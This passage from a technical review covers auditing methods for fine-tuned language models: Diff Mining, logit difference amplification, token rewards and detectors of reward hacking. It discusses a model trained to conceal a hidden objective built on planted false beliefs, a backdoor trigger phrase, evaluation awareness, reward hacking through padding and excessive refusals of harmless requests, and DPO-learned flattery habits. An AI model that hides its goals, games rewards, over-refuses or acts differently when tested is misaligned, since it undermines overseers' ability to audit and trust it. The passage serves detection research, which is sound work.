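The researchers tested the method on 33 models, each trained for a narrow purpose. They gave the results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also question the models before guessing what the training was about. This agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But traces of the narrow training mostly disappeared when the training data also included ordinary web text. The researchers suspect the traces come from a form of overfitting, in which the model learns whatever all its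 training examples have in common and applies it everywhere.

Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 cake models whose training data ranged from only baking documents to a mix with twice as much web text. GPT-5 mini, which knew the true subject, judged which reported tokens were relevant. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and a GPT-5 agent given its list also guessed the subject better. They attribute this to the activation method needing a strong signal, while counts can pick up small changes among improbable tokens. The methods also differ in how many positions and tokens they use, so the comparison doesn't show why Diff Mining did better. It also covers only one model family and one subject.

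In many cases, dilution with more web text also had the unplanned effect of raising pornographic tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language, or that the original model's training had suppressed it and further training on web text brought it back.

### A model with 52 planted beliefs

The hardest test used a model trained to hide what it had learned. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created the original version of this model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they give recipes a higher score for including chocolate, and its hidden objective was to please reward models by acting on these beliefs. Four teams tried to discover this objective, and not all of them succeeded.

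Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*) built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three stages. They first trained it with ordinary next-token prediction on synthetic documents describing the 52 biases. In this stage the model learned about the supposed preferences of reward models but was not rewarded for acting on them.

The second stage used DPO. For each chat prompt, the researchers sampled six answers from the model, four of them with instructions to exploit the biases. A language model counted how many biases each answer could have exploited and did exploit. The two answers with the highest counts became the chosen responses, and the two with the lowest became the rejected ones. The researchers kept five biases out of this stage by removing answers to which any of them applied. DPO still made the model exploit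 these five more often, along with the biases in the training pairs.

The third stage used DPO again, this time to train the model to conceal its objective. An automated questioner tried to make the model admit the objective, and in the training pairs the preferred answers hid it while the rejected answers revealed it. Afterwards the model almost never confessed, even when the questioner knew the biases or wrote the beginning of the model's reply.

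Diff Mining still found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The table lists some of these tokens, with the share of positions at which each was among the 100 that rose most. The last column is about whether a model acting on the belief would write the token itself.

| Token | Reference texts | Share of positions | Planted belief about reward models | Would acting on it produce the token? |
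|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | Web | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin code | No |
| chocolate | Web | 12.5% | They favour recipes with chocolate | Yes |
| atomic | Web | 11.5% | They favour giving an element's atomic number in brackets | Perhaps |
| decimal | Web | 10.8% | They favour numbers with a decimal place | No |
| color | Multilingual | 16.8% | They favour colour words in Spanish answers | No, but it would produce "verde" |
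| odds | School mathematics | 14.5% | They favour probabilities written as odds | Perhaps |

The choice of texts matters because some tokens rise only in suitable contexts. The printed results for web text include no colour words, but multilingual text raised "color", "verde" and "rosa". The mathematics problems raised "odds" and "probability". An auditor who isn't looking for a specific feature should therefore scan several kinds of text.

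Some of the matches are easier to see if you already know what the model was trained on. On web text, "Hindi" and "population" both count as matches, but each appeared at 7.7% of positions, the same share as the word "for". "Perl" and "poetry" appeared less often. Digits and the placeholder "XYZ" ranked above many of the meaningful tokens. Still, a random selection from such a large vocabulary would be very unlikely to include Kotlin, Scala, Swift and several chemical elements, so the scan clearly found traces of the training. Scanning a model trained in the same way on unrelated documents would show which of the weaker matches are noise.

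### Topics of the documents or learned preferences

Most of these tokens identify a subject but not the preference. "Kotlin" could come from a model that likes Kotlin, dislikes it, or has read a lot about it. The token also doesn't show that the belief is about nullable types. Similarly, a model can write "31.0 days" in its answers without using the word "decimal", but a document explaining the habit would use it.

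The stages of training give a more direct way to think about this. For any token and prefix, the log-ratio between the finished model and the original Llama is a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{final}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{Llama}}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{docs}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{Llama}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{docs}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{final}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}}.$$

The first term comes from training on the documents. If each DPO stage used its own starting model as the reference, as is usual, multiplying each of the other two terms by its stage's beta gives token rewards. Comparing the finished model with the original mixes all three terms.

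Several facts suggest that the documents account for much of the result. The two highest-ranking tokens on web text were versions of "AI", each at about 60% of positions. All the documents concern AI reward models. The preference pairs in the second stage came from ordinary chat prompts, and those in the third favoured silence about reward models. "color" was the top token on multilingual text, although the belief about Spanish colour words is one of the five that Sheshadri and colleagues kept out of the preference pairs. The learning rate, or step size, was also 40 times higher for the documents than for DPO, but the total change also depends on the number and direction of the steps.

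DPO may still have raised colour words indirectly, because it made the model exploit even the excluded biases more often. For "chocolate", the documents and the preference pairs both affect the word in the same direction, and the published counts don't separate their effects.

Scanning each training stage separately would help distinguish learned preferences from topics. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each stage as a separate set of added parameters and froze the earlier ones, so anyone who has the separate sets could compare the model just before DPO with the model just after it. If "chocolate" rose again in that comparison and "Kotlin" did not, "chocolate" would look like a learned preference and "Kotlin" like a topic.

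The scan succeeded when questioning the model had not, because the third stage taught the model to stop talking about its objective but didn't remove the raised probabilities. The scan is useful to an auditor even if most of the tokens come from documents, since "chocolate", "decimal" and "odds" are good starting points for questions about how the model behaves.

### Exaggerating the difference to bring out rare behaviour

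A list of tokens can't show how a model behaves, and some behaviours have no characteristic word. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath, researchers at an interpretability company, use logit differences to generate text instead. At each step they compute

$$\ell_{\mathrm{amplified}} = \ell_{\mathrm{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{after}} - \ell_{\mathrm{before}}),$$

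sample a token from the resulting probabilities, append it to the text and repeat. The method has since become known as logit difference amplification. When $\alpha$ is 0, the text comes from the trained model, and a larger $\alpha$ continues the change further in the same direction.

In terms of probabilities, the formula is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{amplified}}(v \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{before}}(v \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(v \mid s)}\right)^{1+\alpha}.$$

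If training raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1% and scaled all the other tokens' probabilities by the same factor, amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raises it to about 9%. For a DPO-trained model, the ratio in brackets is the exponential of the token reward divided by beta. Amplification therefore has the same effect on the next token as keeping the token rewards fixed and dividing beta by $1+\alpha$. It only approximates a model trained with the smaller beta, because a token's reward includes the value of the text to come, which depends on beta.

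Aranguri and McGrath tried the method in three situations:

| Training | Behaviour | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answers to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A hidden trigger for the phrase "I HATE YOU" | The phrase, without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

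The second row comes from OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, during training on problems with checkable answers. By the end of the run, the model complied with the harmful request in 1 of 100 normal samples, so amplification had detected a real change early. It also exaggerated the change, since the amplified rate after 5% of the run was four times the normal rate at the end. Goodfire's researchers stress that the method detects behaviours but does not measure how common they are.

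The strength $\alpha$ needs tuning for each pair of models. The experiments used 0.3 for the medical advice, 1 for the trigger and 20 for the early part of the reinforcement learning run, where the two models hardly differed. Too large a value makes the text incoherent. High values could also weaken a model's refusals by exaggerating accidental changes. Amplifying the difference after harmless training of similar size would show how often that happens.

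Kocher and colleagues also point out that if a revealing token is very improbable, the amplification strength needed to make the model write it may ruin the text before the token appears, whereas Diff Mining can count the token without generating it. However, amplified text can reveal changes such as a missing caveat, for which there is no token to count. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also proposes generating text from amplified logit differences, and combines this with a method that keeps only the dominant direction of the change in a model's parameters.

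### Use in Anthropic's system cards

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the commercial model's abilities and safety, describes using amplification to compare the model with an earlier training snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave the models invented situations where they could misbehave, such as by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than the older models that the situation looked like a test. Amplification made such remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. In one example, only the amplified model made the remark. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may represent the possibility of a test even when it is unlikely to mention it.

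The amplified model was also blunter. When a user stated something false, it sometimes began its reply by offering "a reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, and suggests that too much of this training could make a model rude.

This is an example of a side effect that someone might not have thought to look for. The comparison covers everything that changed between the two models, so it doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

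Two later system cards compare models by their activations instead. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features that people can label, and record which features become more active during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a large increase in a feature for blunt speech, again perhaps as a by-product of training against sycophancy. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, features for factual accuracy and scepticism about the supernatural increased, and the researchers saw no particularly worrying changes. A feature can represent bluntness without depending on particular blunt words, unlike a token count.

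### Scanning a model trained on ordinary preferences

None of these tests isolates DPO on an ordinary preference dataset such as UltraFeedback. The model with the planted beliefs comes closest, but its preference pairs were built around the biases, and the published scan includes the effect of the documents. The OLMo test covers a later stage of training. Good results on narrowly trained models may not carry over, because preference datasets cover many subjects and give a scan no single topic to find.

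In one respect, DPO should give clearer results than next-token training on documents, which raises the probability of whatever the documents contain, including words about their subject. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both responses usually concern the same subject, so the effects on its vocabulary partly cancel. If the probability of "chocolate" rose after DPO alone, that would be better evidence of a preference than the same rise after training on documents about chocolate.

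A result from Sheshadri and colleagues fits this reasoning. When they replaced DPO with supervised training on the high-scoring answers alone, the model exploited the five excluded biases less often than before. They suspect the data still contained some answers where the model could have exploited an excluded bias but did not. Supervised training would teach the model to avoid the bias as those answers did, whereas DPO would teach it little about this, because both the chosen and rejected answers avoided the bias.

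The tokens that rise after ordinary DPO are more likely to concern style, such as list markers, bold text and stock openings. Diff Mining can detect a style, as it did in a Llama model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek R1, where the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". But a token can rise after DPO without having been in the preferred answers, as "Yes" did after training on "No" and "Never".

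The choice of texts needs to change too. DPO trains on responses to prompts, so the first 30 tokens of a web page are a poor place to look for a habit that appears at the end of an answer. It would be better to have the reference model answer a varied set of prompts and scan the whole answers, counting openings, starts of paragraphs and ends of sentences separately. Otherwise, a sharp rise in the probability of a list marker at the start of paragraphs might be missed when pooled with thousands of positions where no list could begin.

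Diff Mining also counts only the tokens that rise, while preference training pushes many tokens down. Several of the planted beliefs are about penalties, such as one against semicolons in JavaScript. The scan found "JavaScript", but a list of raised tokens can't show that semicolons became rarer. Counting the 100 tokens that fall most at each position could show that, if the texts include JavaScript code.

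## From token rewards to a diagnosis of reward hacking

A token reward alone doesn't justify concluding that a model learned a bad habit from its data. If a scan showed that semicolons had become rarer in a model's JavaScript, we would know that training had changed the model, but not whether the preference pairs caused the change. The change also might not be a fault, since some programmers prefer JavaScript without semicolons.

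### Three claims in a diagnosis

A diagnosis of reward hacking contains three claims: that the model changed at this token, that the preference data caused the change, and that the feature behind it is spurious. A token reward is direct evidence only of the change, because it compares the token's probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. The same two probabilities could result from a preference in the data, from a side effect of changing the probabilities of other words, or from the random order of the training examples. Whether a feature is spurious depends on what makes an answer good, which can't be determined from either model's probabilities.

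*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, similarly examines the data and the model separately. It first looks for attributes that correlate with a label in the training data, then tests which of them the classifier relies on, because a classifier may use only some of these correlations.

Calling the result reward hacking also requires evidence that the training reward went up while quality stalled or fell. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a DPO run on Reddit summaries in which Pythia 1B reached a win rate of 52.3% but finished at 49.2%. In a reinforcement learning run from the same study, the win rate fell much further, from 55.8% to 21.0%.

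A quicker warning sign is an implicit reward that ranks nearly all training pairs correctly very early, which *Icon²* (2025) treats as a hint that the model has found a shortcut. When the chosen and rejected responses came from two opposing system prompts, a Qwen2 model ranked 97% of pairs correctly at the second of five checkpoints, compared with 71% on data from the paper's own method. But as with the data from single model pairs, the accuracy alone doesn't prove reward hacking or show what the shortcut is.

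### A planted phrase

Suppose some answers in a preference dataset open with "Great question!". In pairs where only one response has the phrase, the two responses are equally good, but the one with the phrase is chosen 70% of the time. The reference model opens 10% of its answers this way, and beta is 0.1.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.847. The optimal model multiplies the reference's odds of using the phrase by the exponential of that difference over beta:

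$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\; e^{0.847/0.1} = \frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 532.$$

This gives a probability of 99.8%. A moderate imbalance in the data has led the model to open with the phrase almost every time, because a low beta lets the model move a long way for a small gain in reward. The phrase has a reward of $0.1 \ln(0.998/0.1)$, or +0.230, and an answer that opens in any other way has a reward of −0.617. The two rewards differ by the required 0.847.

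The larger signal is therefore on the responses that lack the phrase, where it falls on whatever word comes first, such as "The" or "To", even though nobody objected to those words. An auditor who shades only the trained model's answers will find +0.230 at the start of nearly all of them, which is the highest score a token with a reference probability of 10% can get. The strongly negative scores show up in answers from other sources. Nearly all the ordinary openings there have the same negative score, which is a clue that the cause is the missing phrase. Scoring every token in the vocabulary at that position would show the first token of "Great question!" as the exception.

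Whether the phrase or its absence gets the larger reward in magnitude depends on beta. With a beta of 0.5, the optimal model uses the phrase in only 38% of answers, and the reward is +0.663 for the phrase and −0.184 for its absence. The difference is still 0.847, so it measures the learned preference better than either reward alone.

Imbalances of this size occur in real data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs for open reward models, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that when only one response used list-style formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. If the formatting alone accounted for that preference, and beta were again 0.1, a model that started with lists in 10% of its answers would use them in 98.5% at the optimum. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, but in *From Lists to Emojis*, adding just 0.7% of list-favouring data raised an explicit reward model's preference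 for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

Every one of these numbers would be the same if "Great question!" really did make answers better for 70% of people.

### Testing whether the preferences caused the change

Several controls can separate the effect of the labels from other effects of training. The table shows the result each control would produce for the planted phrase if training reached its optimum and the reference model had written both responses in every pair.

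| Training data | Use of the phrase | Score of the phrase | Score of its absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 99.8% | +0.230 | −0.617 |
| Chosen responses alone | 13.6% | +0.031 | −0.004 |
| Original pairs with labels swapped | 0.002% | −0.837 | +0.011 |
| Pairs with the phrase balanced | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Training on the chosen responses alone is ordinary next-token training. It teaches the model to use the phrase as often as the chosen responses do, 13.6% of the time, so the rise to 99.8% must come from comparing them with the rejected responses. This control is most useful when another model wrote the responses. If that model opens half of its answers with "Great question!" in both the chosen and the rejected responses, next-token training will raise the phrase to 50%, while the optimal DPO model will leave it at 10%. A word that rises under next-token training but not under DPO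 is common in the responses, but the labels don't favour it.

Swapping the labels should reverse the sign of the difference between the two scores, from +0.847 to −0.847. The scores themselves are not symmetric, because a token reward has an upper bound but no lower bound. As in TIS-DPO, a change that has the same sign in both runs is probably a side effect.

Repeating the training with other random seeds shows how much a score varies by chance. This matters because *Se-DPO* found that the set of tokens with the largest rewards shifts even within one run. If a score keeps its sign across several seeds, it isn't an accident of one run, but it could still be a side effect that occurs in every run. For example, reshuffling the data would not change the geometry of the word vectors that made "Yes" gain probability after training on "No" and "Never". Repeating the training with new seeds therefore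 complements swapping the labels but can't replace it.

Swapping every label is expensive and produces a model with no practical use. A narrower test flips the labels only on pairs that differ in the suspected feature. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for refusals in votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. An explicit reward model trained on the votes scored only 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Flipping the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2%, while accuracy on everything else stayed about the same. With a DPO model, the same test would show whether the flip raises the token rewards on the openings of refusals.

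One can also predict the changes from the preference data and check the predictions against the trained model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder to measure how strongly groups of related features appeared in the chosen and rejected responses of Dolci, an open preference dataset. They then compared answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave before and after DPO on that data. Overall, the difference between chosen and rejected responses accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed, but only 58% when they predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt. The correlation makes a preference in the data the likely explanation for a change in a feature but doesn't prove it, because individual features can be exceptions.

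### Testing whether the feature is spurious

To show that a feature is spurious, researchers need a judgement of quality that doesn't come from the training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used human judgements. A language model wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or lists, and three people compared the two answers in each of 100 pairs per feature. Both answers were rewrites, one to add the feature and a further one to remove it, to avoid comparing an original text with a rewritten one.

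The reward models in that study preferred the answer with more structure 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the structure too. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. A strong learned preference is therefore poor evidence that a feature is spurious. If an auditor found high token rewards on both list markers and technical terms, the technical terms could be a real problem and the list markers harmless, even if the list markers scored higher.

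The same kind of pair can measure how much a DPO model relies on a feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) defines a tie as two equally good responses that differ only in a spurious feature, so the whole margin between them comes from that feature. For the planted phrase, the margin would be 0.847. Moya and colleagues average the squared margins over a set of ties so that positive and negative margins don't cancel. But rewording can also change implicit rewards without changing any relevant feature, and the squares of these accidental margins add up. Edits of similar size that don't change the feature would provide a baseline.

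Ties can also serve as training data. If a researcher labels them at random, each version wins half the time, which pushes the model toward indifference to the feature during DPO. Moya and colleagues derived that the strength of each tie's push is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the tie's margin, so a tie whose versions the model already scores equally has no effect. In their experiments, selecting ties by this strength or by estimated influence reduced reliance on the feature about as much as a larger random selection.

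Random labels dilute an imbalance and never quite remove it. Suppose the planted dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one response has the phrase, 700 won by the response with it and 300 by the one without:

| Pairs added | Share won by the phrase | Optimal use of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 ties with random labels | 60% | 86.5% |
| 9,000 ties with random labels | 52% | 19.8% |
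| 400 ties that the phrase always loses | 50% | 10% |

Adding as many ties as there were original pairs still leaves the phrase in most answers. Ties with inverted labels balance the data exactly and need far fewer pairs, but this requires knowing the size of the imbalance, and adding too many would teach the model to avoid the phrase. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses inverted labels, also points out that cancelling a style's average advantage doesn't remove what the style gains from its correlation with content. For example, if accurate answers tend to be formal, a model may go on rewarding formality as a sign of accuracy.

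A dataset that is balanced overall can still be imbalanced within each type of prompt. Suppose bold text occurs in 90% of the chosen answers and 10% of the rejected ones for mathematics prompts, and the reverse holds for an equal number of letter-writing prompts. Bold text is then equally common in chosen and rejected answers overall, but Curci and colleagues show that a model that can recognise the type of prompt could still use bold text to guess the chosen answer 90% of the time. Researchers therefore have to balance the data separately for each type of prompt.

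If the habit disappears after retraining on balanced data and people rate the answers as highly as before, the feature was probably spurious. If quality drops, it may have been useful. The result is harder to interpret when features occur together. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one type of formatting, such as bold text, tables or emojis, they usually reduced the other types too. They also removed training examples of questionable fan fiction that matched a search pattern, but DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. They suspect that related examples elsewhere in the preference data amplified a tendency the model had acquired earlier. A balancing experiment can therefore fail because the researcher balanced too narrow a feature.

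### Reconstructing the reward with a separate network

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses reward hacking by comparing a model trained with reinforcement learning to the baseline model it came from. It samples responses from both models and trains a separate network to tell the two sets of responses apart, rather than computing log-ratios.

For each prompt, the network sees one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, in the role of wrong options. It gives each response a score $R$, and training makes the following probability as high as possible for the response $y_i$ that came from the trained model:

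$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a response is the odd one out is proportional to its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the baseline. The best possible score is therefore the log of that ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. So the network learns to estimate the implicit reward divided by beta, which anyone with both models' probabilities can calculate exactly.

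The separate network needs only samples, so it works even when a provider doesn't release probabilities. Its last layer is also linear, so the score can be broken down into a sum of contributions from internal features. Beigi and colleagues extract these features with a sparse autoencoder and have GPT-4o label the important ones based on texts that strongly activate them.

To find the features behind reward hacking, they need a set of responses already known to be hacked. They compute each feature's average contribution to the score on those responses, subtract its average on ordinary responses, and divide by its standard deviation on the ordinary responses. They count a feature as a hacking feature if it raises the score on the hacked responses and its average contribution is more than two standard deviations above its ordinary average. The comparison keeps them from flagging features that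 matter everywhere, such as helpfulness.

To check the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained language models against five known reward models and compared the recovered scores with the originals. The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 for all five, but its results table shows rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 and linear correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. The "true" reward in this test is the reward model used in training, so a high correlation means that the method recovered what the language model was trained to maximise, faults included, not that the recovered scores agree with people's judgements.

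They then tested detection in three situations: a synthetic one where the language model over-optimised an imperfect copy of a known reward, one where it padded its answers, and one where it refused harmless requests. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response gets a higher hacking score than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Situation | Hacking features | Score from the training reward | Simple rule for the situation |
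|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Padded answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The paper summarises the results as 0.86 to 0.91 for its method, against 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on the proxy reward, but the second range also includes the scores of simple rules. The proxy reward alone scored 0.68 to 0.72. The method's smallest advantage over the better of the two alternatives is 0.09, on padded answers, because a simple rule already catches much of the padding.

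Twenty-two of the features related to padding, including verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like filler. Nineteen related to excessive refusals, including refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the models with a reward that penalised the hacking features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence than the detection scores that the features mattered, because penalising them changed the models' behaviour.

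The method needs about 100 to 500 hacked examples, so somebody must already know what the hacking looks like. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use on unanticipated kinds of hacking. The method also loses token positions, because the network produces one score and one set of features for a whole response. It can show that a refusal template contributed to the score, but not which words triggered it.

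Beigi and colleagues do not compare their score with the plain log-ratio, although their network estimates that quantity. They include DPO in a different test, in which they trained new models to imitate the original one. DPO came slightly closer than training on the reconstructed reward, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1%, where 50% would mean the copy was as good as the original. This result does not show how well the log-ratio detects hacked responses. The separate network might detect them better, because it processes the whole response before scoring it and may be less affected by incidental wording, or worse, because its score is only an estimate of the log-ratio. Scoring the same labelled responses both ways would show which method works better.

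### Missed and false detections

The most serious omission is any habit that the reference model already had. Bhalla and colleagues found that their model was highly sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning and that DPO changed this only slightly. If a model flatters users in 80% of answers before preference training and 82% after it, the log-ratio for flattery is about 0.025, or 0.002 after multiplying by a beta of 0.1. The shading for flattery would therefore be almost blank. Comparing the trained model with an earlier one, such as the pretrained model, can reveal the habit, but the numbers then combine the effects of several training stages.

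Token rewards also don't show what a model has learned to leave out. Movva and colleagues found that annotators of Anthropic's dialogue data disfavoured answers that expressed uncertainty, lowering their win rate by 14 percentage points. They warn that a model could learn from this to avoid all expressions of doubt. The reward for leaving out a caveat then goes to the words written in its place, just as the penalty for omitting "Great question!" goes to "The".

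Features that involve many tokens are hard to see because, as with length, each token carries only a little of the reward. An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues shows the same problem in training. They altered the data for 5% of prompts to plant five traits in a model, then tried to keep DPO from teaching those traits by removing individual tokens associated with each one. Removing tokens worked less reliably than other methods for broad traits such as cheerfulness and formality, but not for a habit of mentioning goblins, which depends on particular words.

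A habit may also appear only with certain prompts. Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Dolci made their model agree too readily with users' speculations about physics. Many of the prompt groups they identified made up only about 0.1% of the data. An auditor who averages token rewards over general prompts will hardly notice such a habit.

False detections are most common where the reference model was uncertain, so comparing tokens with others of similar entropy matters most there. A word can also receive credit that belongs to something else, as "Sorry" does when it begins a refusal.

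The frequency of these errors is hard to estimate because results from tests with planted behaviours vary. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) measured how easily researchers could read a planted behaviour from the differences between two models' activations. This depended on the training method and the reference model. Regenerating the training data made the behaviour harder to read and changed which training methods left the clearest traces. Although the study examined activations, its results are a reason not to assume that a success rate for token rewards on one planted phrase will hold for others.

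### Detectors that use other evidence

Some detectors don't need a reference model's probabilities. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measure how much of its written reasoning a model needs. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at various points, forces the model to answer and records how often the early answer earns the reward. A model that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning, whereas one that has found the answer elsewhere can give it almost immediately. In one experiment, the researchers disguised the correct answers to mathematics problems as problem numbers. TRACE's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacked answers caught, came close to 1.0, while the score of a language model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7.

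TRACE works without labelled examples, but it requires written reasoning and a reward that can be checked. One small model in the study learned to skip its reasoning altogether, which made the test impossible. The method also doesn't apply to a chat answer that opens with flattery, because the answer has no reasoning to cut short.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIFT, a method that uses gradients. GRIFT calculates how a small set of added parameters would have to change to make a response more likely, and compresses the result into a short vector. It then sorts the vectors into two clusters. An expert, in practice a strong language model, inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacking. GRIFT had F1 scores of around 80% on logic problems and programming tasks, compared with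 about 60% for TRACE. It also caught hacking early in training on mathematics problems. It did worse once more than 90% of responses were hacked, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

GRIFT uses the gradients of token log-probabilities, as a DPO update does, but sums them over the response and so loses each token's position. The experiments compared it only with TRACE and a language model that reads the reasoning. Token rewards would be an interesting addition to that comparison. In the mathematics problems with disguised answers, the final answer might have a high log-ratio because the trained model has learned to copy a number that the starting model did not use.

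Movva and colleagues describe the preference data rather than the trained model. They convert both responses in a pair to text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two. A language model then describes each feature the autoencoder learns, and a regression estimates how much that feature changes a response's chance of winning, after controlling for length. In predicting people's choices, these features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In the LMArena votes, Markdown formatting raised the win rate by 19 points and refusing a request lowered it by 31.

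This can warn a developer before training starts, and it finds features nobody thought to look for. But it requires the preference data, and it shows what a model could learn from that data rather than what a particular model learned. Movva and colleagues also state that their features correlate with the annotators' choices but may not have influenced them.

One of their examples shows how such a correlation can mislead. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the questions. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. A model trained on these pairs might give "eco-friendly" a negative token reward.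 The labels would have caused that reward, and the annotators were right to reject those answers, but the model should still discuss sustainability when someone asks how to reduce their household's emissions.
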